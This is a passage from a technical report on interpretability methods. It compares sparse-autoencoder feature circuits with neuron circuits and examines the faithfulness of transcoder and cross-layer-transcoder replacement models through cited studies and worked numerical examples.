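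Some scores predict a feature's effects better than others. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) examined the pairs of features and behaviours to which one discovery method gave the largest coefficients. In four sets of results, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects of gentle steering, and had the opposite sign for 21–50% of the pairs. However, an attribution score predicted the steering effects of the same features. Attribution may therefore predict the effects of small changes to a feature, even where a strong statistical association has the wrong sign.

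## Circuits of learned features compared with circuits of neurons

Researchers also use attribution scores to find circuits. The method works with any kind of unit, so they can compare circuits of learned features with circuits of the model's own units on the same task, using the same faithfulness score. If cleaner units make explanations more faithful, feature circuits should reach a given score with fewer units.

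### How to find a feature circuit

Marks and colleagues developed the usual method on Pythia-70M, with four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement:

| Structure | Start of the sentence | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
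| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |

Each sentence has a partner in which the verb's subject changes between singular and plural, such as "The parent" for "The parents". Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer. They treated each feature at each token position as a separate node, and found a circuit in three steps:

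1. Estimate how much the task score m would change if the node had its activation from the partner sentence. The estimate, called the attribution, is

   attribution = (slope of m with respect to the activation) × (activation on the partner − activation on the original)

2. Keep every node whose attribution is larger in size than a chosen threshold.
3. Set all other nodes to their average values at that token position, run the model, and calculate the circuit's faithfulness.

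Suppose a "plural subject" feature has an activation of 4 on "The parents" and 0 on "The parent", and m rises by 0.5 for each unit of activation. The attribution is 0.5 × (0 − 4) = −2. Its magnitude exceeds a threshold of 0.1, so the feature enters the circuit. A feature for the word "the" has the same activation on both sentences, so its attribution is 0.

The slope at a single point can give the wrong estimate. In the earlier example of y = ReLU(z − 1), using the slope at z = 3 gives a predicted drop in y of 3 when z is set to zero, but the true drop is 2. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points between the original value and the replacement value. At ten evenly spaced points from z = 0.3 to z = 3, the slope is 0 three times and 1 seven times. The average is 0.7, so the predicted drop is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. A similar calculation scores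 the connections between nodes.

### The original evidence for features

Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of Pythia-70M's performance on agreement. When they applied the same method to what they called neurons, they needed about 1,500 to explain half of it. Feature circuits also did better on completeness. Ablating a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance, but they had to ablate hundreds of neurons to get the same result. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly more interpretable than the neurons.

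These numbers depend on two choices that made the task easier, either for both kinds of circuit or for feature circuits alone. First, Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards and left the earlier layers intact, because early features mostly detect particular words and the held-out sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit.

Second, the feature circuits could include error nodes. An error node holds an SAE's whole error term, which accounted for 1–15% of the variance, and counts as one node even though it contains 512 numbers. Marks and colleagues acknowledged that this made the comparison with neurons unfair, so they also tested feature circuits without error nodes. Removing the errors of the residual stream SAEs severely disrupted the model and lowered the highest faithfulness any circuit could reach. Removing only the attention and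 MLP errors did less damage.

The circuits that people could interpret were also less faithful than the main result suggests. In the circuit for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including nodes until 86 remained, to keep the number of labels manageable. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, although its nodes suggested a sensible algorithm in which some features detect the subject's number and others carry it past the end of the clause.

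Features had a clearer advantage in a practical test. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. They found a circuit of 67 features, judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, and ablated those. On biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession, accuracy rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of answers that matched the person's gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%. The researchers could not repeat this with "neurons" because they found almost none of them interpretable. Even when they used labelled data to choose and ablate the 55 neurons that contributed most to the gender bias, accuracy reached only 75.5%.

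### Which neurons?

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, whether or not a nonlinearity came before it, so most of the "neurons" in these experiments were not neurons in the sense used here. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this choice made the model's own units look much worse than they are.

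Suppose an MLP neuron that detects plural subjects has an activation of 2, and its column in W₂ is (1, −1, 1, 1). The neuron then adds (2, −2, 2, 2) to the residual stream. A circuit of neurons needs one node to include this signal, while a circuit of MLP output coordinates needs four. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the MLP output has 4,096 coordinates, one neuron's signal can spread over thousands of them, and each coordinate also receives signals from many other neurons. Like the coordinates of the residual stream, output coordinates lack the nonlinearity that makes neurons natural units to interpret.

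Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four agreement tasks. For each task, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find circuits and 40 others to evaluate them. They scored the model by the difference between the logits of the two verbs, added units to the circuit in order of attribution, and set the units outside it to their averages. The features came from Llama Scope, a published collection of SAEs, and the feature circuits could again include error nodes.

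With integrated gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates with similar scores. This removed most of the apparent advantage of SAE features, though circuits of features were still somewhat smaller. The reason may be that attributions varied more among MLP neurons and had more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for more of the effect. The most important neurons were spread more evenly through the model than the most important output coordinates, which were concentrated in the last two layers.

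### RelP

The rest of the gap closed when Arora and colleagues changed the attribution method. Relevance patching, or RelP, also multiplies a change in activation by a slope, but it takes the slope from a linearised version of the model. This version gives the same output as the original on the input in question. Only the calculation of slopes changes, according to four rules:

- Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size. RelP treats the divisor as a constant.
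- The SiLU function, which many newer models use in place of the ReLU, multiplies its input u by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on u. RelP treats that number as a constant.
- Attention adds up information from different tokens with different weights. RelP treats the weights as constants.
- A gated MLP layer multiplies two numbers to get each neuron's activation. RelP halves the slope through this product.

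An extreme case shows how the first rule helps. Suppose a normalisation step divides the vector (10, 0, 0, 0) by the root mean square of its entries, √(100/4) = 5. The first entry becomes 10/5 = 2. If the 10 were 11, the divisor would be 5.5 and the result would still be 2, so the ordinary slope is 0, even though setting the 10 to zero would remove the signal completely. Integrated gradients also gives the wrong answer, because the result stays at 2 until the entry reaches zero. With the divisor held at 5, the slope is 1/5 and the attribution to the entry is 10 × 1/5 = 2, which is correct.

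The half rule prevents double counting. If a neuron multiplies 2x by 3x, its activation is 6x². At x = 1 the activation is 6, but the slope is 12, so multiplying the slope by x attributes 12 to the input, twice the actual activation. Halving the slope gives 6. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, the attributions to a layer's inputs add up to the layer's output.

*RelP* compares these estimates with the results of activation patching on indirect object identification in eight models. RelP predicted the effects more accurately than ordinary attribution patching, which uses the slope at one point, particularly in the residual stream and MLP outputs. It also needs only one backward pass through the model to calculate the slopes, while integrated gradients needed ten in the agreement experiments. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, however, which uses attention heads and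 whole MLP layers as units, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for RelP, the same as for one version of ordinary attribution patching.

### About 200 neurons

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on the agreement tasks, and neuron circuits were about as small as SAE circuits. RelP slightly improved circuits of SAE features for MLP outputs but not for the residual stream. Neurons also kept their advantage over other coordinates when the researchers found the circuits without partner sentences, and when they used zero ablation instead of mean ablation. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, neuron circuits were competitive with circuits of features from another SAE collection, Gemma Scope, and a wider SAE made little difference.

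This is strong evidence against the belief that circuits need learned features to be small. It is stronger still because the SAE circuits could include error nodes, each of which adds a whole vector of unexplained activation but counts as only one node. Arora and colleagues make the stronger claim that neurons are more faithful than learned features. They are right about coverage, since neurons leave no reconstruction error and including all of them gives back the original model, but the two kinds of circuit scored roughly equally.

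The tasks were simple, however, and every sentence followed one of four templates. Llama Scope was the only SAE family in the main comparison, and a better SAE might need fewer features. The result also covers only the MLP layers. Attention layers kept running when the researchers ablated neurons, so a faithfulness near 1 does not mean that 200 neurons perform the whole task. Both methods add units in order of estimated importance rather than searching for the smallest possible circuit, so a circuit's size depends on the quality of the estimates as well as on the units.

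The comparison also does not settle whether monosemantic units help, because Arora and colleagues did not measure how monosemantic their neurons were. If the important neurons each respond to one concept, the result is compatible with the view that monosemantic units give small circuits, and only the assumption that researchers must train an SAE to get such units is wrong. If the neurons are polysemantic, a circuit can score well without monosemantic units.

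Some learned features may work well because they resemble neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) measures how closely a transcoder's Jacobian (the table of how strongly each output responds to a small change in each input) matches that of the MLP layer it replaces. In late layers of three Gemma 3 models, six published transcoders scored 0.1–0.2 lower than neurons on a scale where a perfect match is 1. Transcoder features that closely resembled neurons scored almost as well on their own as the whole transcoder. The remaining features scored only about 0.1 in most layers.

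### Small circuits that are still hard to read

A circuit of 200 neurons is small for a model that has hundreds of thousands, but it is not a readable explanation. The connections between neurons are a bigger problem. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons, they still needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They list the number of neurons as a limitation and suggest grouping neurons together.

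Arora and colleagues tried grouping neurons on the question of which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic researchers had used cross-layer transcoders to study this question in a different model, and found groups of features for steps such as "Texas" and "say a capital". In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Arora and colleagues found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups that matched the earlier ones. Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

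These interventions are good evidence that the groups have roughly the effects their names suggest. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions fitted a clear story, which favours plausibility. The other 234 neurons also had high attributions. The "86 nodes" circuit for agreement had the same weakness, since in both cases people could follow only a small part of what mattered.

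Circuits can be much smaller in models trained to have sparse neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a circuit in one such model that predicts a verb such as "eat" after a story about a hungry character who went looking for something to do. Of 15 further circuits, 14 reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 with at most 50 neurons, and the median was 12 neurons.

### Feature circuits with low scores

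Feature circuits have done worse on harder sentences. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) studied garden-path sentences, which lead readers towards one structure and then turn out to have another. After "The guitarist knew the song", a full stop would make the song the thing the guitarist knew, while "was" would make it the subject of a new clause. A comma and "was" separate the two readings of "After the politician signed the bill" in the same way. The task score was the difference between the model's preferences for the two continuations.

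| Model | Sentence type | Features in the circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | "The guitarist knew the song" | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70M | "After the politician signed the bill" | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "The guitarist knew the song" | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | "After the politician signed the bill" | 182 | 0.23 |

The score of 3.48 is as bad as the low scores. Suppose the features that favour one reading add 5 to the model's task score and the features that favour the other subtract 4, so the model scores 1. A circuit that includes all of the first group, but only enough of the second to subtract 1.5, would score 3.5. Hanna and Mueller think their circuit probably left out many features that favour the garden-path reading.

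They set the thresholds high to keep the circuits small enough to label every feature by hand. A faithfulness near 1 would have taken many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and more than 1,000 in Gemma-2-2B, which was too many to label. Automatic labelling did not help, because it tended to describe the words that activated a feature and miss the grammar. The low scores therefore show only that these circuits were too small, not that feature circuits cannot be faithful.

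Predictions based on the labels were still correct. Hanna and Mueller amplified the features they had labelled as subject detectors, switched off the object detectors, and made related changes at the verb. In Pythia-70M, this reversed the preferred reading of the sentences about the politician, and the opposite changes did the same for the sentences about the guitarist. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. The results held on nearly 16,000 further sentences. An explanation can identify real causes and predict the direction of their effects even when it accounts for a small part of the behaviour.

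The evidence from Gemma-2-2B is weaker. For the guitarist sentences, the probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to one in a billion. This made the full stop more likely than "was", but Hanna and Mueller note that some other continuation had probably become more likely than either.

### Consistency and specificity

A circuit can score well on average and still describe few individual examples, or consist of parts that are necessary for everything the model does. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested for both problems in five models with up to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks including addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification and science questions.

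A task's circuit consisted of the units whose attributions were in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples of the task.

- **Consistency** is the average share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. Suppose three examples have the lists {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, E, F} and {A, G, H, I}. The circuit is {A, B}, the shares are 50%, 50% and 25%, and the consistency is 42%.
- **Specificity** compares two kinds of damage. If ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy by 60 points, and ablating the other tasks' circuits lowers it by 25 on average, the specificity gap is 35 points.

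Circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers were consistent but not specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse:

| Units | Attribution method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

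In Li and Subramani's tests on Gemma-2-2B, circuits of features from residual-stream SAEs were modestly more consistent than circuits of neurons, but no more specific. Consistency averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Wider SAEs did not make the feature circuits more consistent. These results are weaker than one might expect from monosemantic features, because a feature for a concept should be active whenever a task involves that concept and inactive otherwise.

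The feature circuits were about ten times smaller than the neuron circuits, with 226 features on average against 2,242 neurons, and ablating either kind did similar damage. Much of the difference in size comes from how the circuits were defined. For neurons, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616. For features, they took the top 10% of the 10,700 to 31,100 whose activation differed between an example and its partner. The lists of neurons were therefore 8 to 22 times longer. The SAE errors also stayed in place during the ablations, and in one layer they made up 53% of the variance.

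Low consistency is not always a fault. For indirect object identification, 256 features appeared in at least half of the lists, and ablating all of them left Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at 100%. But ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples. This is expected if features are monosemantic, since a feature for "Mary" should not help the model answer "John". A faithful account of the task might have to describe a rule for choosing features instead of a fixed list. Low consistency is harder to justify for agreement, where thousands of different sentences depend on the same distinction between singular and plural.

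The choice of attribution method also mattered. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of units they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task and model, circuits from integrated gradients and RelP had an average overlap of 0.23 when the units were heads and MLP layers, and 0.16 when they were neurons. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56 with heads and MLP layers as units. The units named in an explanation can therefore depend more on the attribution method than on the task.

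## Replacement models that reach the same output by a different computation

Researchers can use transcoders to replace every MLP layer of a model at once, producing a replacement model whose steps are easier to read than the original's. An explanation of the replacement model is faithful to the original only if both models take the same steps.

### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, applied this approach to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, both from Anthropic. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for the smaller model and 30 million for Haiku. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer 3, for example, is

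ŷ₃ = D₁₃z₁ + D₂₃z₂ + D₃₃z₃

Here z₁ stands for all the feature activations at layer 1, and D₁₃ is the decoder from layer 1 to layer 3. The loss adds up the reconstruction errors at every layer and a sparsity penalty for each feature:

λ tanh(c × decoder length × activation)

The decoder length is the norm of the feature's concatenated decoder vectors, and c is a constant. The tanh function rises steeply from 0 and then levels off at 1, so the penalty approximates the number of active features.

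Cross-layer features shorten explanations when several layers repeat the same work. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary per-layer transcoders gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1, and the average path from the prompt to the output fell from 3.7 links to 2.3.

The full replacement model is a poor substitute for the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder, it agreed with the 18-layer model on the most likely next token for only 50% of test prompts, and per-layer transcoders did worse. The prompts were harder than average because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those where the original model's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

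They therefore built a local replacement model for each prompt they studied. It keeps the attention patterns and normalisation divisors from the original model's run, and adds back each layer's reconstruction error. If an MLP layer's output is (3, 1) and the transcoder predicts (2.5, 1), the local replacement model adds (0.5, 0). It matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because of these corrections. If someone changes an earlier activation, the correction stays at (0.5, 0), even if the transcoder's true error has changed.

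An attribution graph describes the local replacement model's computation. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of a link from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight that is fixed for that prompt. The strengths of the links into a feature add up to its input, so links of 3, 1 and −0.5 give an input of 3.5.

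In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had paths from the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their initials, and then to features that promote "DAG". Graphs can have millions of links even for short prompts, so to show these paths the researchers pruned the graph to about a tenth of its nodes, which lost about 20% of the explained behaviour, and then grouped similar features by hand.

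Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error terms. The completeness score (where higher is better, unlike for circuit completeness) is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on important nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that reaches it from the prompt through features only. If 80% of every node's input comes from features and tokens, the completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 for paths of two links and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 for paths of four. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had similar completeness scores (0.80 and 0.78), but their replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

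### Testing the graphs on the original model

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the graphs correctly predict effects in the original model. In one test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graphs. The rank correlation was 0.72. This is evidence that the graphs show which features affect which others, though the comparison ignored whether an effect was positive or negative.

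Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed, because with attention held fixed, a direct link between two features is a fixed weight, and a test of that link alone will nearly always succeed. The informative tests involve chains, where suppressing feature A weakens B, and the change in B should then weaken C.

They also made the same changes to the activations of the original and local replacement models, and compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. For example, the original's activations might move by (1, 0) and the replacement's by (0.8, 0.6), which gives a cosine of 0.8 and an error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The differences grew over further layers, especially in the size of the changes.

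Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the activations more accurately and had more interpretable features. The researchers call this a test of mechanistic faithfulness, but in this report's terms it measures causal faithfulness, since it compares responses to changes.

The case studies gave more encouraging results. For "36+59=", the graph for Haiku had one set of paths for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have been 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

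These tests were lenient because the researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, often had to reverse a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, and tended to use the range of layers where the effect was largest. They say their circuits may be accurate "at a very coarse level".

The graphs also omit why attention moves information from one token to another. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active after "(b)", but not how the model identified the date next to B as correct.

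### A feature for one memorised input

These experiments measure how far the replacement model departs from the original, but it is hard to tell why when nobody knows the original's mechanism. Olah therefore studied a layer that computes the absolute value of each entry of its input:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

The right explanation has two features for each entry of the input, one for positive values and one for negative values. Transcoders found almost exactly these features when most entries of the training inputs were zero and the rest were random numbers between −1 and 1.

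Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), in the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature that is active on p and writes p to the output. The three features for positive values of the first three entries stopped being active on p. The layer itself does not treat p differently from any other input.

A simplified transcoder shows what can go wrong. It has four features, and we consider only inputs whose first three entries are 0 or 1 and whose other entries are 0:

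z₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 0.6x₂ − 0.6x₃)
z₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₃)
z₃ = ReLU(x₃ − 0.6x₁ − 0.6x₂)
z₄ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

Each of the first three features writes to its own entry, and the fourth writes to all three.

| Input | Feature activations | Transcoder's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
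| (1, 1, 0) | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0 | (0.4, 0.4, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

The sparsity penalty is lower for this transcoder because p activates one feature instead of three. If p is common and inputs like (1, 1, 0) are rare, this reduction outweighs the extra error. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the frequency of p multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty.

The fourth feature is monosemantic on these inputs because it responds only to p. A researcher could easily label it, but would wrongly conclude that the layer had memorised p. Language models do memorise some text, so we cannot dismiss every such feature as an artefact.

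A transcoder's computation can differ only so much from the original model's. Olah points out that a per-layer transcoder has to predict the correct output after each layer, which is like requiring two sorting algorithms to have the same list after every pass. The transcoder can still use a different mechanism within a layer.

### Matching the Jacobian

One remedy is to train the transcoder to respond to small changes in the same way as the original layer. A layer's Jacobian records these responses. On the first three entries at p, the Jacobians are:

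| | Response to x₁ | Response to x₂ | Response to x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first output | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original, second output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Original, third output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Transcoder, each output | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both give the correct output at p, but in the transcoder the first output also depends on the second and third inputs. Olah added a penalty for the squared difference between the two Jacobians, which in this example is 6 because six of the nine entries differ by 1.

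Computing the whole Jacobian would be impractical for a language model. If a layer has 4,096 inputs and outputs, its Jacobian has nearly 17 million entries. Multiplying both Jacobians by a random vector v and comparing the results takes much less computation, because backpropagation can do this without building either Jacobian. In the example, suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1 at random. The squared difference between the results is 12 if all three entries are equal and 4 otherwise. All three are equal a quarter of the time, so the average is ¼ × 12 + ¾ × 4 = 6, the same as for the full comparison.

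With this penalty, the feature for p disappeared in Olah's toy model, but the features for the first three entries still did not quite match the ideal ones.

A transcoder can learn features with large weights and very negative biases that correct its Jacobian without making its mechanism right. Suppose a feature's activation is ReLU(100x − 99.9) and its decoder weight is 0.01. At x = 1, its activation is only 0.1 and it adds 0.001 to the output, but it adds 1 to the Jacobian. The transcoder can use such features with little penalty because their activations are small. Olah found that a tanh penalty, which is closer to counting active features, reduced the problem.

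With superposition, an exact match to the model's Jacobian may be the wrong target for a transcoder. Suppose a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also help represent other concepts. When the concept is present, Olah expects the model's Jacobian to have one strong component for that concept and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten components would reproduce the interference from those other roles as well as the mechanism. In the toy model, we can tell that a transcoder has a bad Jacobian, but in a language model we do not know how close the match should be.

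### Two steps that become one

Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to depart from the original, because their features can skip layers. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, built a two-layer network by hand to test whether they do so. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

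e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

The second has one:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1 and b = −1, then e = 1 and f = 0. If c = 1 and d = −1 as well, then g = 1 and h = 0, so i = 1 and the whole expression is true. If c and d are equal instead, g and h are both 0, so i = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers' outputs perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs for which the expression is true, and wrote the right values to both layers. The other four handled the cases where one of the XORs is false. A per-layer transcoder could not do this, and its second-layer features read e, f, g and h as the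 real neuron does.

A feature for the input (1, −1, 1, −1), for instance, could have the activation ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) and write 1 to each of e, g and i. The label "a and c are true, b and d are false" would describe it exactly. But an explanation that uses this feature implies that i does not depend on e. If we set e to zero between the two layers, i falls to ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0 in the original network but stays at 1 in the lookup table. Lange and colleagues likewise found that cutting the connection between the layers broke the original network.

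The shortcut is attractive because it costs a feature little to write to more layers. Suppose the penalty is simply the decoder length times the activation, without the tanh. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), three ways of producing e, g and i have these costs:

| Active features | Joint decoder length | Separate length for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| One each for e, g and i | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 |
| One for e and g, another for i | √2 + 1 = 2.41 | 2.41 |
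| One for e, g and i | √3 = 1.73 | √2 + 1 = 2.41 |

Training normally penalizes the joint length of a feature's decoder vectors, so the single feature incurs the smallest penalty. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, its joint length is only √N. A Top-k transcoder has no such penalty, so training does not discourage the extra decoders.

The last column shows a remedy that the researchers suggested but had not tested. This remedy removes the advantage of the single feature over the pair. Someone who tried it on cross-layer transcoders for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers. The tanh may be one reason, because it limits the penalty on each feature and so still favours using fewer features.

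Shortcuts like this can conflict with the reason for using cross-layer transcoders. One feature is a good summary of several layers that strengthen the same Copenhagen signal, but when one layer computes something that the next transforms, the explanation needs a feature for each step. Ameisen and colleagues suspected such a problem in the Copenhagen example. Their per-layer graph showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two kinds strengthened each other, but their cross-layer graph showed none of this.

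### Evidence from language models

We do not know the true circuits of a language model, so the evidence that a replacement model computes its output differently is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small in similar ways. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. We would expect this if the cross-layer transcoder's early features do computation that GPT-2 small does in later layers.

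They also compared published transcoders for Gemma 2 2B on several dozen prompts. Nearly all the contribution to the top output came from features in the first two layers in the cross-layer graphs, but was spread fairly evenly across layers in the per-layer graphs. Different groups had trained these transcoders, so differences in training may explain some of this result. If the model repeats a computation across layers, a cross-layer transcoder would also shift it towards the early layers, even if the transcoder skipped no steps.

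The per-layer and cross-layer graphs explained one prediction differently. In the MIT software licence's phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", Gemma 2 2B predicts the last word with near certainty. The per-layer graph had late features for forms of "sell" and others for lists of present-tense verbs, which together made "sell" more likely. This suggests that the model combines general grammar with some memorisation. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb-list features and connected the output mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply recalls the text.

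The researchers found that the verb-list features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Steering against the features made the model write "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up. This is good evidence that the features help determine the form of the verb, so an explanation without them probably omits a real step. But it does not show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Lange and colleagues accept that the model might use a lookup table for this text, in which case some of the structure in the graph would come from the per-layer transcoders and not from the model.

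In an online discussion of this work, one critic said that unfaithful circuits matter only if they give wrong predictions about new inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on inputs other than 1 and −1. The lookup table can fail this test. A simplified version with four features like the one above, each adding 1 to i for one of the true cases, gives the correct i for all 16 training inputs. But if a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the original has e = 2 and i = 1, while all four lookup features are inactive, so the prediction is i = 0.

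The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions on new inputs, since two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. The difference in method matters to anyone who wants to change an intermediate result, or who uses circuit tracing to check whether a model's written reasoning matches its internal steps. The critic's test is still useful, since it is often easier to run than an intervention and would have exposed this shortcut.

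### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Per-layer transcoders avoid shortcuts across layers, but their features may still not match what happens within a layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They looked for features whose encoder and decoder directions both closely matched those of the same MLP neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. They treated each neuron as two units because the models have gated MLP layers, in which a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative.

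These neuron-like features were a minority in most dictionaries but were active much more often than the rest. In one transcoder two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they made up 8.9% of the features and 63.8% of the feature activations. They were much less prominent in the early layers of most models.

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared Jacobians using the cosine similarity between all their entries, a measure from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues. In the memorisation example above, the two Jacobians at p have a similarity of 3/(√3 × 3), or about 0.58. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the whole transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP layer's was about 0.3. The transcoder's neuron-like features alone also scored about 0.3, and its other features scored about 0.05.

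A few dozen active features cannot reproduce the Jacobian of a layer with 10,240 neurons, so a score of 0.3 is better than it sounds. The difference between 0.3 and 0.05 is more informative, because it suggests that most features that do not copy a neuron help the transcoder reconstruct the layer's output without matching how the layer responds to its input. But the measure covers only small changes to the input and gives little weight to features that are rarely active.

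Retraining gave similar results for Top-k transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs that differed only in their random starting weights and counted the features that appeared in both:

| Features in the transcoder | Found with both seeds | Copies of neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

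Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only roughly doubled the number of stable features, and at every size about half or more of the stable features were copies of neurons. JumpReLU transcoders were an exception. With about 262,000 features, they had 67,000 stable ones, of which at most 13,000 were copies of neurons. The paper does not explain what the other stable features represent, so its results do not show that neurons are all that transcoders can reliably find.

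Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement model directly from neurons. They kept the few dozen strongest activations in each MLP layer, set the rest to zero, and applied a fitted linear correction to the layer's output. This model's predictions were closer to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, than the transcoders' predictions were, even though it reconstructed the layer outputs less accurately. They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

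The comparison favoured the neurons because the researchers trained the linear correction partly to reduce this divergence and did not train the transcoders to do so. Karvonen's results on sparse autoencoders show that even brief training on the model's output can make a large difference. Without the correction, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures.

Their study of arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B tested the features by intervention. Earlier research had traced much of the model's addition to 28 neurons in one layer. In a published transcoder, 87 features wrote to the same part of the activation space, and 63 of these had decoder directions close to the neurons'. Ablating different sets of features had the following effects:

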